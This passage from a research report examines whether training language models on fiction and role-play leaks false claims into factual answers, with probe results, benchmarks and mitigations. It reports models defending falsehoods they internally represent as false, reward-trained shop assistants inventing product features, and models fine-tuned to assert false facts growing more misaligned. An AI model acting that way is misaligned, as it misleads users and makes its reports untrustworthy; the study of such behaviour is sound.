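They adjusted the probe's scale for each model so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also borrowed two tests of belief from Slocum and colleagues. In one, they made the model appear to have stated a falsehood, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they followed the falsehood with a question whose answer depended on it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

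| Training | Movement from false (0) towards true (1) | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to speak as the character but had little effect on what it represented as true. Asked questions such as "What is your name?", it gave the character's identity in 98.4 per cent of its answers. When challenged, though, it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs, often while staying in the role. It defended 64.9 per cent of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it did not give way to every challenge. The learning rate was 20 times PIP's, so the small effect on what the model represented as true was not due to a low one.

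However, the training answers may have contained few false claims. All the characters shared the same 300 questions, and the three printed in the paper are about who the character is, whether people can truly change and what smell brings back a memory. The Darwin character can answer all three without mentioning the aether. Training on a dataset like PIP's, where requests for explanations get invented answers, might change the probe's results more.

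### How much the probe moved

The three figures for movement in the table measure different things. The 0.05 is the average movement of the falsehoods that the characters would have believed. The 0.124 is how much further those falsehoods moved than the ones the characters would have rejected. The 0.28 is the average movement in the two categories that emergent misalignment affected most, which were denials of atrocities and praise for people responsible for them. The 56 and 82 per cent beside it cover all 13 categories.

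The figure for character training also depends on the layer and the probe. It comes from layer 30 of the model's 80, where Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe fitted on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format. At layer 56, where such a probe worked well, the figure was 0.201 with a new probe fitted to the trained model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 when the team kept the original probe's weights but reset its scale. All these results are in the same direction, but the largest is nearly ten times the smallest.

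Jayabahu gives another reason to be careful about fitting a new probe for each condition. In one version of the game with the ally and the rival, a newly fitted probe ranked the secret numbers correctly 8.0 per cent of the time, while a probe carried over from another prompt did so 98.6 per cent of the time. Both probes were perfect on conversations with allies, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

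Plausibility may also raise a falsehood's score. After ordinary fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters would have believed had an average score of 0.43. If training raised that average by only 0.05, it was about 0.38 beforehand, already more than a third of the way to "true". Claims that educated people once believed probably resemble true statements in ways that obvious falsehoods don't.

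Even so, the probe's scores were related to the models' behaviour. Models with ordinary fine-tuning defended a falsehood about 7 per cent of the time when the statement's probe score was one standard deviation below the mean, and 27 per cent of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

In the models with emergent misalignment, this connection largely disappeared. They often defended falsehoods in every category, including simple ones such as "K2 is the tallest mountain above sea level". Yet in the Llama model, the probe's scores for ordinary factual falsehoods changed by only 0.01, so the model was defending claims that its internal activity still represented as false. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general reluctance to back down, which the models somehow learned from bad medical advice.

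### What the role-play study leaves out

Sturgeon and colleagues tested the fine-tuned characters with the same sort of system prompt they used to create the training answers. Darwin's prompt told the model that it was Darwin, that it knew nothing of DNA and that it must never break character. A false answer under these instructions is part of playing the role. The study doesn't show how the models would answer questions about light or heredity without the prompt, which is what matters for factual spillover.

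The team left the prompt out of one check. They fitted new probes to models trained on 30 characters, including fictional ones such as Gandalf and HAL 9000, and found the new probes almost identical to the original (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning largely preserves how the model represents truth. But the team averaged the scores across all kinds of statement and did not ask the models any questions. The main results also cover only the historical characters, whose beliefs people once held sincerely. A model might separate claims about Gandalf's world, which nobody ever seriously believed in, more sharply from what it represents as true.

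### Where fictional statements fit

Even without special training, models do not treat fictional statements simply as false ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 models' responses to true, false, fictional and invented statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is fictional, and a model has probably read about the place. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is invented, with names that the researchers generated and checked against databases and the web.

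The team estimated how familiar each kind of statement was to a model from the probability that the model assigned to its main names. For statements about cities, Llama 3.3 70B's average probability was 24.8 per cent for true statements, 24.0 for false, 18.2 for fictional and 2.1 for invented. By this measure, fictional places were much closer to real places than to invented names. True and false statements were almost equally familiar, so a probe that detected familiarity would be a poor guide to truth.

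In one experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of a prompt, then asked whether a real statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", was true, false or neither. They measured the percentage of true statements that each model stopped calling true. For cities, the median across models was 27 per cent after fictional statements and 51 to 53 per cent after invented ones. For word meanings, it was 34 per cent after fictional statements and 49 to 67 per cent after invented ones. When the fictional statements were all correct within their own stories, the figure for cities was 17 per cent.

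Familiar fiction therefore changed the models' judgements, but less than unfamiliar inventions did. Some of the changed answers may have been overly cautious, because the count includes "neither" as well as "false". Dies and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, but if training has a similar effect, stories set in Hogwarts may be safer to train on than stories full of new names.

In another version, they fitted a new probe with the fictional statements labelled as true and counted how many factually true statements it no longer marked as true.

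| Statements labelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Invented | 0.8 to 0.9% | 3.0 to 3.1% | 5.1 to 5.7% |
| Random numbers, with no language | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

These percentages, which combine the results for all 21 models, are far lower than those from the prompts. The experiment can't show that the models still represented the truth while giving wrong answers, because the new labels changed only the probe. The 100 statements in the prompt had changed what the model was processing. The low figures show that a probe can classify fictional statements as true without misclassifying many real ones. For cities, fictional statements caused more of these errors than invented ones, the opposite of the result from prompts, and random numbers often caused about as many as either.

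The type of probe made a much larger difference. With a simpler probe, based on the average activity for true and false statements, labelling random numbers as true caused the probe to stop classifying about 79 per cent of the true statements about word meanings as true. Dies and colleagues attribute this instability to the probe because the models were the same in both cases.

### Knowing a fact and reporting it

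Training can make a model's statements differ from what it represents as true, which makes probes more important. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that became less likely to admit ignorance after fine-tuning on questions and answers. Probes could still identify which questions were beyond its knowledge. The model still had this information, but the training had impaired its ability to express it.

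In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a more deliberate kind of training. Their title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it.

Two Llama models played a shop assistant before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for satisfying users. The prompt described three products, and a user asked for one with a particular feature. The table shows how often the eight-billion-parameter model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

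| What the prompt said about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one case, a user wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the prompt did not give the screen type for two of the three televisions on sale. Before the training, the older, seven-billion-weight model pointed this out. Afterwards, it wrote that those two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

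To find out whether the training had confused the models, Liang and colleagues also asked them about the features in a multiple-choice format and used the probability of each answer as an estimate of belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being true. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1, meaning that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. If it asserts only the two statements it considers unlikely, the index is again 0.01, but r is -0.99, which indicates lying.

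The index rose by 0.285 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, but was mostly not confused about it. Similarly, most of the warm models in the Oxford study kept their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test but made more mistakes in conversation.

The shop test required the models to use facts in the prompt rather than facts stored in their weights. The reward also gave them an incentive to mislead users, which a reward for good stories need not do. The index would be hard to apply to a storytelling model, because an answer such as "a supernova is whatever the night remembers" neither asserts nor denies anything.

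After the training, flowery language with no substance became more common but had no measurable effect on how well people chose products. True statements that left out something important did harm their choices, and the harm per statement nearly doubled. The contrast is more reassuring for metaphor, because an ornate description of a supernova may also do little harm if it still includes the explosion.

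So even if probes showed that a model trained to tell stories had kept its knowledge, it could still answer a question about a medicine with fiction.

A model that still represents the truth may become more misaligned when trained to contradict it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports fine-tuning a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to assert various false facts. All the fine-tuned models stated their false fact, but those that internally still favoured the true one more strongly became more misaligned. This is a correlation across facts, and the facts that are hardest to dislodge may also be the most blatant to deny, which could itself explain the misalignment. The result may also not apply to fiction, because these models learned to assert falsehoods without being instructed to, whereas a model that writes a story on request need not present it as fact.

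## How can spillover into factual answers be measured?

None of the experiments on poems, stories or role-play fully measured factual spillover, but researchers already have the methods to do it.

### The models to compare

Researchers fine-tune one copy of an ordinary assistant on fiction and metaphor, and another copy, the matched control, on literal answers. They then ask the original assistant and both copies the same factual questions. Comparing the fiction-trained copy with the original shows how much training changed its answers in total, and comparing it with the control shows how much of that change came from the fiction and metaphor.

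The two sets of training data should contain the same number of examples, cover the same subjects and have answers of similar length. The same author, human or machine, should write both sets, and both copies of the model should train with the same settings.

Matching the prompts is harder. "Describe the taste of a supernova" has no natural literal answer, and a control model that learned to reply "supernovae have no taste" might become unusually good at correcting mistaken questions. "Explain how a supernova happens" has a literal answer, but training the fiction model to respond with a fable would teach it to answer factual requests with fiction. A reasonable compromise is to keep the topic the same and change only the kind of writing requested, so that one model learns from "Write a fable about a supernova" and the other from "Write a plain explanation of a supernova". A second pair of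 models could train on the same fables and explanations, but with the prompt "Write something about a supernova" for both, to show how much the difference in prompts matters.

A control trained on good explanations might also become more accurate than the original assistant. This problem may have affected the cold models in the Oxford study. Researchers can check for it by comparing the control with the original.

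Each training run involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the team should repeat every run with several random seeds. It should also vary the number of training examples, perhaps using 500, 2,000 and 8,000, with a separate control for each number. Five seeds, three dataset sizes and two kinds of data would take 30 training runs, which is practical for a model as small as PIP's. Varying the proportion of fiction to literal answers would be a poorer method, because the literal examples could teach the model when to avoid fiction.

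### How three models changed without any fiction

Training on plain facts can change a model so much that comparing it only with the original assistant would be misleading. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026, *InstructReplay*) fine-tuned three assistants, each with about 3 to 4 billion weights, on 9,600 questions with short factual answers. They did this once with facts from technical documents and once with facts from recent biomedical articles. They then gave the models five general tests. The table shows averages over the six trained models.

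| Test | How the model answers | Change in score (points) | Typical answer before | Typical answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | In writing | −44.9 | 190 words | 20 words |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | In writing | −28.0 | 242 words | 42 words |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | In writing | −36.0 | 122 words | 54 words |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | In writing | −30.5 | 46 words | 23 words |
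| General knowledge (MMLU) | Multiple choice | −0.4 | – | – |

The training answers averaged about 30 words or word fragments, while the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. After training, the models gave short answers to all kinds of prompts. Asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lower case, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." On the reasoning test, the scoring software could not extract an answer from 45 per cent of responses, up from 6 per cent before training.

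MMLU scores alone would not have shown any of this, because the team computed them by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options, without having it write an answer. A fiction-trained model could likewise give the correct option the highest probability but write a fable when a user asks the same question.

MMLU differs from the other tests in subject as well as format. None of the four written tests measures recall of general facts, so the result doesn't show that written factual answers would have become 35 points worse. Using the same questions in multiple-choice and written form can separate the effect of format from that of subject. If the fiction-trained model does worse than the control only on the written versions, it probably still has the facts.

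The results also show why the two sets of training answers should be similar in length. Across 60 models the team had trained by various methods, those whose answers shortened the most tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84.

Matching the length is necessary but not enough. In one version of the training, Shi, Kou and Zhou mixed in general requests with answers from an existing dataset. The models' mathematical solutions stayed the same length, but their scores still fell by 4.3 points. When each model instead trained on answers it had written itself before the training, the loss was 0.2 points. This method cut the average loss over all five tests from 28.1 to 2.4 points. Unfamiliar writing can lower scores whatever its subject, which is a reason to have one author write both the fiction and the control's answers.

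### Which prompts to test

The trained models should answer plainly factual, ambiguous and plainly creative prompts, each with and without the system prompt that asks for imaginative answers.

| Prompt | Without the creative system prompt | With the creative system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | The main test of factual spillover | Tests whether a user can still get a plain fact |
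| "Tell me about the Moon." | Tests whether the model invents things when nobody has asked for fiction | Fiction is acceptable |
| "Write a fable about the Moon." | Checks that the training worked | Checks that the training worked |

The creative prompts check whether the training took effect. If the fiction-trained model writes no more imaginatively than the control, the training may have been too weak to cause factual errors, so their absence is little evidence that training on fiction is safe.

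Researchers need to decide in advance how the model should answer factual questions under the creative system prompt. A developer might want it to stay in character at all times, or to drop the character for a sincere question. The main spillover figure should come from factual questions asked without that prompt, where a fable is clearly out of place.

Some factual prompts should resemble the training prompts, because unwanted behaviour can reappear on such prompts even when the model's answers to ordinary questions seem safe. Others should follow a story in the same conversation. The test should also include questions about invented names, since a model can answer accurately about real things and still treat made-up ones as real.

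Researchers should choose the difficulty of the questions as carefully as the wording. If the original assistant already fails nearly every question, training cannot make it fail many more. Researchers can use a trial run to find questions that the original usually answers correctly, but they should ask each question several times. If they ask only once, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, and all the models would then seem to get worse when asked again.

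### How to sort the answers

Sorting answers into five categories distinguishes a change of style from a loss of accuracy, which a simple mark of right or wrong would not do.

| Category | Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" |
|---|---|
| Correct and literal | "Canberra." |
| Correct but figurative | "Canberra, the quiet stage on which a continent argues with itself." |
| False | "Sydney." |
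| No usable answer | "A capital is wherever the map falls asleep." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |

The scoring rules should count a correct answer with an invented detail as false. For example, if a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Canberra, which French sailors founded in 1788", the city is right, but a user would take the rest as fact too.

False answers and unusable ones both count as errors, because factual spillover includes evasion. Abstentions don't, since a model that admits ignorance has misled nobody, but they remain in the total number of questions:

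error rate = (false answers + unusable answers) ÷ all questions

factual spillover = error rate of the fiction-trained model − error rate of the control

The same subtraction, applied to correct but figurative answers, measures style leakage. Researchers should also report the difference in abstentions, to show whether the model is simply guessing more often.

### A worked example

In an invented example, each model answers the same 1,000 factual questions. The original assistant gets 300 wrong, the control 330 and the fiction-trained model 390.

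The fiction-trained model's error rate is 9 points higher than the original model's. The control model, fine-tuned without fiction, has an error rate 3 points higher than the original's, so 3 of the 9 points probably come from fine-tuning in general. The remaining 6 points are the spillover into factual answers.

If the control had instead made 270 errors, fewer than the original, the same subtraction would give 12 points, more than the total rise. Fine-tuning might help, with fiction more than cancelling the benefit, or the control's explanations might have made its answers more accurate. Researchers should therefore publish all three error rates along with the difference.

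To find out how precise the 6-point figure is, researchers can compare the two trained models question by question.

| | Control correct or abstained | Control made an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction-trained model correct or abstained | 560 | 50 | 610 |
| Fiction-trained model made an error | 110 | 280 | 390 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Only 160 questions separate the models, 110 that the fiction-trained model alone got wrong and 50 that the control alone got wrong. With b = 110, c = 50 and n = 1,000, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

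(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

This gives a difference of 6 points, with a range of about 3.5 to 8.5. If each model had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the range would have widened to about 1.8 to 10.2 points. Using the same questions removes the chance that one model got an easier set.

The formula treats the questions as independent, but a model that gets one question about an obscure battle wrong will tend to get others about it wrong too. To account for this in their tests, Shi, Kou and Zhou repeatedly resampled whole groups of questions that shared a source, keeping each question's results paired across models.

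The interval also applies to only one pair of trained models. Suppose five pairs, each trained with a different seed, show spillover of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. The average is still 6, but a standard interval calculated from the differences between runs is about 2 to 10 points. Asking the same models thousands more questions would hardly narrow it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between training runs.

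### Short questions about remembered facts

The most direct tests consist of short questions with one correct answer, which the model answers without documents or search tools. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 such questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, leaves open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions in the original SimpleQA set, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept 1,000 questions and corrected some of the answers. A judge model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

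The marking rules have a serious gap when applied to a fiction-trained model. The judge must ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. If the question were about Australia's capital, "Canberra, which French sailors founded in 1788" would count as correct. The rule makes sense for measuring recall, but a spillover experiment needs a second mark for the accuracy of whatever else the model says.

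Declining to answer can also distort the scores. Epoch AI, an independent research group that tests models, first ran *SimpleQA Verified* using only the questions themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess and retired its earlier scores. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

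A spillover experiment should ask each question without the instruction to guess, to see what users would experience, and again with it, to see what the model can recall. However, the instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", which might lead a model trained to play along with make-believe to make up an answer. Researchers could replace it with a plain request for the most likely answer.

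Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update of another recall test, reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those not answered correctly, including those the model declined. Suppose a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 220. Its hallucination rate is 100 ÷ 320, or 31 per cent. If training makes it guess wrongly on all 220, its hallucination rate rises to 100 per cent, but the change would not show in a report of accuracy alone, because accuracy stays at 68 per cent.

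These tests are deliberately difficult, which limits their use with small models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recall test, FACTS Parametric, made up of 2,104 questions that five strong open-weight models all failed to answer correctly. Researchers usually need open weights to control the training fully, so many of the models they could study would start with very low scores. Easier questions would be more sensitive to damage, even though the leading models already answer them well.

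### Longer answers and supplied documents

Long answers give a model more room to invent facts. Programs that check these answers usually split them into separate claims and look for evidence about each one. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a checker called SAFE uses a language model to split the answer, searches the web for each claim, and judges whether the results support it.

Metaphor can cause errors when a checker splits an answer into claims. If an answer says "A supernova is a star's last and loudest song, the explosion that ends its life," a program that reads it literally might extract two claims, that a supernova is a song and that it is an explosion, and mark the answer half false. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a newer checker, VeriScore, that extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account. VeriScore should handle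 this answer better. But if an answer called a supernova "a newborn star's first cry," VeriScore could discard the phrase as imagery and miss the error of placing a supernova at a star's birth.

Researchers therefore need to test how well answers are split into claims separately from the fact-checking. *EAVer* (2026) does this by comparing the extracted claims with a reference list, but it matches them by how similar their wording is. A correct literal version of a metaphor might share few words with the reference, so people should check the matches for figurative answers.

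The percentage of supported claims can also mislead when answers change length. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, a Mistral model made about 63 claims per biography before finetuning, and reference documents supported 29.6 per cent of them. After finetuning on Wikipedia text, it made about 10 claims, with 54.9 per cent supported, so the number of supported claims per biography fell from roughly 19 to 6 even though the percentage rose. The model also declined to answer 26.9 per cent of the time, up from 1.2 per cent. A fair comparison needs the percentage of claims supported, the number supported and the rate of declined answers.

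Other tests measure whether a model's answers are faithful to a source. FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and asks it to summarise, rewrite or answer questions using only that text. Cheng and colleagues excluded creative requests, which makes the benchmark suitable for testing whether fiction spreads into ordinary work. They also count evasive responses as inaccurate. One such response, to a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind power, said only that it is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too".

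Like the Huawei team's detector, this test checks whether a document supports the model's claims, not whether the claims are true or the model can recall facts, so its result should be kept separate from the main spillover figure. Combining the two could hide a result like that of Huawei's writing-only model, which added far more unsupported material to summaries but did no worse at answering questions.

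The best published scores show how hard the current tests are for leading models.

| Test | What it measures | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall | 72.1% correct, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| FACTS Parametric | Recall | 76.4% correct, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall and willingness to abstain | 68% correct, autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
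| FACTS Grounding v2 | Faithfulness to a document | 74.2% accurate, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The first figure comes from Google DeepMind (2025) and predates Epoch AI's change to the instructions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score on AA-Omniscience, even though another model gave the most correct answers, because the score subtracts credit for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

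### Why TruthfulQA needs particular care

Many of the studies of warmth, forum posts and harmful advice used TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, says it targets falsehoods models pick up from internet text, "such as common misconceptions or fictional concepts". A model that has started to treat stories as fact should do badly on it. But a low score may have other causes, and the multiple-choice versions have serious flaws.

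*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could choose the correct option up to 79.6 per cent of the time without seeing the question. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by choosing the odd one out. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They found that models scored similarly on both versions, so the older results are probably still sound.

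The two-answer version has a different weakness, because the wording of an answer can indicate whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a small classifier that picks out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy from six features of their wording, again without using the questions. Negation is the most useful feature, since 25 per cent of the true answers start with "No" or a similar word, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones.

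This matters here because training a model to favour fiction could change which style of answer it prefers. A model that has learned to accept every premise might avoid answers that begin with "No", and its score would fall for a reason unrelated to its factual knowledge. The classifier's developers offer a reduced set of 476 pairs, on which the classifier does little better than chance. With fewer pairs, the margin of error would grow from about 2.5 to 3.6 points if the models disagreed as often as in the worked example.

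The models' training data may also include the questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47 per cent of a sample of TruthfulQA questions online. All the models in a spillover experiment start from the same assistant, so this wouldn't favour one over another. But memorised answers may resist damage better than others, in which case the test would understate the spillover.

Having the model write its own answers avoids the problem of clues in multiple-choice options. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) reports that judge models' marks on truthfulness tests agreed with human judgements more closely than multiple-choice scores did. It also found that how informative an answer is is critical to the assessment, which is another reason to separate unusable answers from true ones.

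### When a judge mistakes metaphor for error

A language model will probably have to mark most of the written answers, and its mistakes could look like spillover. Suppose the control and the fiction-trained model each get 330 of the 1,000 questions wrong, but the fiction-trained model phrases 300 of its correct answers figuratively. If the marking model wrongly marks a fifth of those as false, the fiction-trained model's error count rises by 60 to 390. The researchers would then report 6 percentage points of spillover, as in the worked example, even though only the model's style had changed.

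A judge can also be too generous. If it reads "a newborn star's first cry" as a harmless image, it will miss a false statement about what a supernova is. And a judge that is equally unreliable for both models can hide a real difference between them. If s is the share of real errors that the judge catches, f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as errors, and e is the true error rate, then

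measured error rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

When s and f are the same for both models, the measured spillover is the true spillover multiplied by (s − f).

A judge model's errors can make spillover look much smaller than it is. Cheng and colleagues compared judge models with human ratings of 320 responses in their test of faithfulness to documents. Their published rates imply that people found unsupported claims in 68 responses. GPT-5, one of the two judges they chose, marked 115 responses as unsupported, and people agreed about only 46 of those. It caught 68 per cent of the real failures but also rejected 27 per cent of the acceptable responses. With those rates, a true spillover of 6 percentage points would be measured as about 2.4. Checking a long response against a document is harder than marking a short answer, so a judge of short answers should do better.

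Overall agreement with people is a poor way to choose a judge. In the same comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 81 per cent, but it missed 58 of the 68 unsupported responses. It scored well because most responses were acceptable and it accepted nearly everything. *TriQua* (2026) notes that Cohen's kappa, one of the most common statistics that correct for chance agreement, can be misleadingly low when almost all the labels are the same. Researchers should report s and f directly, separately for each trained model and for literal and figurative answers.

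To get those rates, people need to label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. For a figurative answer, each person could write down in plain words what it claims, then compare that claim with the correct fact. For example, they could restate "A star's last and loudest song, the explosion that ends its life" as "a supernova is the explosion of a dying star", which is true. If two people working independently write down different claims, the answer is probably too vague to count as usable.

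Before the experiment begins, the team could also test the judge by writing each of 200 facts and 200 falsehoods in both plain and figurative language and checking whether its marks change with the style. To find less obvious problems, Haas and colleagues had their judge mark each response ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses whose marks varied most. The same method should help find confusing metaphors.

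Once researchers know s and f for a model, they can rearrange the formula to estimate its true error rate:

e = (measured error rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example with no real spillover, the judge catches every error, so s is 1. It wrongly rejects 60 of the fiction-trained model's 670 correct answers, so f is about 0.09. The corrected error rate is (0.39 − 0.09) ÷ 0.91, or 33 per cent, the same as the control's.

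The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels. If people checked a random 100 of the 300 figurative answers and found that the judge had wrongly rejected 20, the number of such mistakes among all 300 could plausibly be from about 40 to 80. This uncertainty spans 4 points in the spillover figure, nearly as wide as the interval from the choice of questions. With only 300 figurative answers, it would be better for people to label them all.

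## Which training methods keep fictional answers out of factual ones?

Developers can reduce the spillover of fiction into a model's factual answers without giving up its storytelling. The main methods are to label the fiction in the training data, mix in literal answers, and keep what the model learns from fiction in a separate update. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from models trained on invented facts, foreign languages or harmful advice.

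### Tagging the training documents

A document tag is a short marker at the start of every training document. The developer masks the tag during training, so the model reads it but doesn't learn to write it. The model can learn to associate the documents' content with the tag.

Nutter and colleagues tried this with their documents about the invented assistant PRISM-4. After ordinary SDF, average belief in known fiction was 51.7 per cent, and average belief in made-up things was 58.8 per cent. Using the tag lowered these figures to 25.7 and 27.7 per cent, and combining it with grafting lowered them to 16.0 and 9.7 per cent.

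The tag prevented roughly three-fifths of the rise in Qwen's belief in made-up things, which was about 6 per cent before training. It also lowered Qwen's score for the trained behaviour by 12.8 points out of 100, about a third of the gain from ordinary SDF, which had raised the score from 24.5 to 60.9.

The toy model of the leak suggests why the benefit and the cost come together. Add a third number, c, for the tag:

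p = σ(a + bx + ct)

Here t is 0 when the tag is absent. When the tag is present, t is 1 if the tag is about as noticeable as the creative request itself, or 3 if it is much more conspicuous. As before, training uses only creative prompts and continues until the model answers 98.2 per cent of them with fiction, but now every training prompt carries the tag.

| Training | Creative prompts, no tag | Factual prompts, no tag | Factual prompts, with tag |
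|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tag | 98.2% | 11.9% | – |
| With an ordinary tag (t = 1) | 93.5% | 6.5% | 20.9% |
| With a conspicuous tag (t = 3) | 67.4% | 2.6% | 41.0% |

The percentages are rates of fictional answers. The more conspicuous the tag, the more the model learns to associate fiction with it. Without the tag, the model then gives fewer fictional answers to factual prompts, but also to prompts that call for fiction. That loss matters little for a storytelling assistant, because its software can add the tag whenever a user wants a story. The last column is more worrying, because it shows that a model asked a factual question with the tag on is more likely to answer with fiction than one trained without a tag.

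A tag like this doesn't indicate whether the text is true. Slocum and colleagues had tried labels that did, and found that a model could still learn claims from documents marked as false. In an informal experiment, the forum user gabeorosan also found that simply stating that a document was false had little effect, but that attributing it to a known fiction author significantly reduced the model's belief in its claims. gabeorosan's explanation is that models learn more from framings like those in their original training text, which is a reason to present a training story as the work of a novelist.

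### Accepting an invention only inside a tag

Sutradhar and Roger designed prompt-conditioned SDF to make a model treat an invented fact as true only while its prompt contained that fact in a tag. Each training example began with a system prompt containing the tagged fact, followed by a document that took the fact for granted. They trained the model to predict only the document. The main version, based on Qwen3-8B, used about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 facts.

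The method also works for facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions about new tagged facts, the model acted on the fact 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 other facts.

Training on documents alone made the model drift from its normal behaviour, so the researchers added other examples. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Other examples were ordinary requests with answers from the original model. In these, the tag was absent, empty or filled with a fact irrelevant to the request. Chats of all kinds made up only 5.6 per cent of the training examples.

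The learning rate determined whether the model believed the false fact without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger compared rates of 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. With the false fact in the tag, belief reached the same level at all three rates within 64 updates. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level at the lowest rate, but the model came to believe the fact at both higher rates.

A low learning rate alone did not keep false facts out of untagged answers. In a separate comparison without the tag, a model trained only on the documents treated false facts as true 56 per cent of the time at the lowest rate, and 67 and 77 per cent at the two higher rates. PIP's learning rate is a sixth of the lowest rate in these tests, but the public preview of its data contains nothing like the ordinary requests that Sutradhar and Roger added.

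They also measured the models' separation scores (100 is perfect) when the prompt contained no tag.

| Model | Real and known fiction | Real and invented |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| Ordinary SDF | 92.5 | 62.0 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 98.5 | 84.2 |

Prompt-conditioned SDF avoided about 70 per cent of the damage on invented things, although its model trained on nearly fifty times as many documents as each ordinary SDF model. The tag may not be the only reason, because the ordinary SDF models apparently trained without the added chats, which could have protected the distinction between fictional and factual answers by themselves.

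Training also weakened the models' internal response to falsehood outside the tag, where it was not supposed to apply. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the ten strongest words were ones like "false" or "wrong". When they put false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the count averaged 1.74 in the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag it was almost zero.

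The developer of a storytelling assistant has a different aim, which is for the model to write inventions without treating them as true. For that developer, the useful part of this work is its method for keeping a trained habit from spreading, which combines a tag, a low learning rate and examples of normal behaviour.

### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves the request out afterwards. Two teams published the idea under the same name in October 2025. One was Tan and colleagues, whose model learned from Spanish answers in capital letters but went on answering in English. The other was Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose *Inoculation Prompting* includes a formula for how much the training should change a model's ordinary answers:

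change = k × (trait in the training answers − trait the original model shows when asked)

The number k measures how fully the effect of training carries over to prompts without the request. In 32 comparisons it was usually close to 1, and somewhat lower for large effects.

Suppose judges score answers for surrealism from 0 to 100. The training answers score 90, and the original assistant scores 10 normally and 80 when a user asks for surreal writing. If the training prompts ask for surreal writing and k is 1, the score of the assistant's ordinary answers should rise from 10 to 20. If the same training answers follow prompts that don't ask for it, the score should rise to 90. The formula predicts that requests work best when they already bring out the trait strongly, and Wichers and colleagues found that such requests usually did. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five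 cases they tested.

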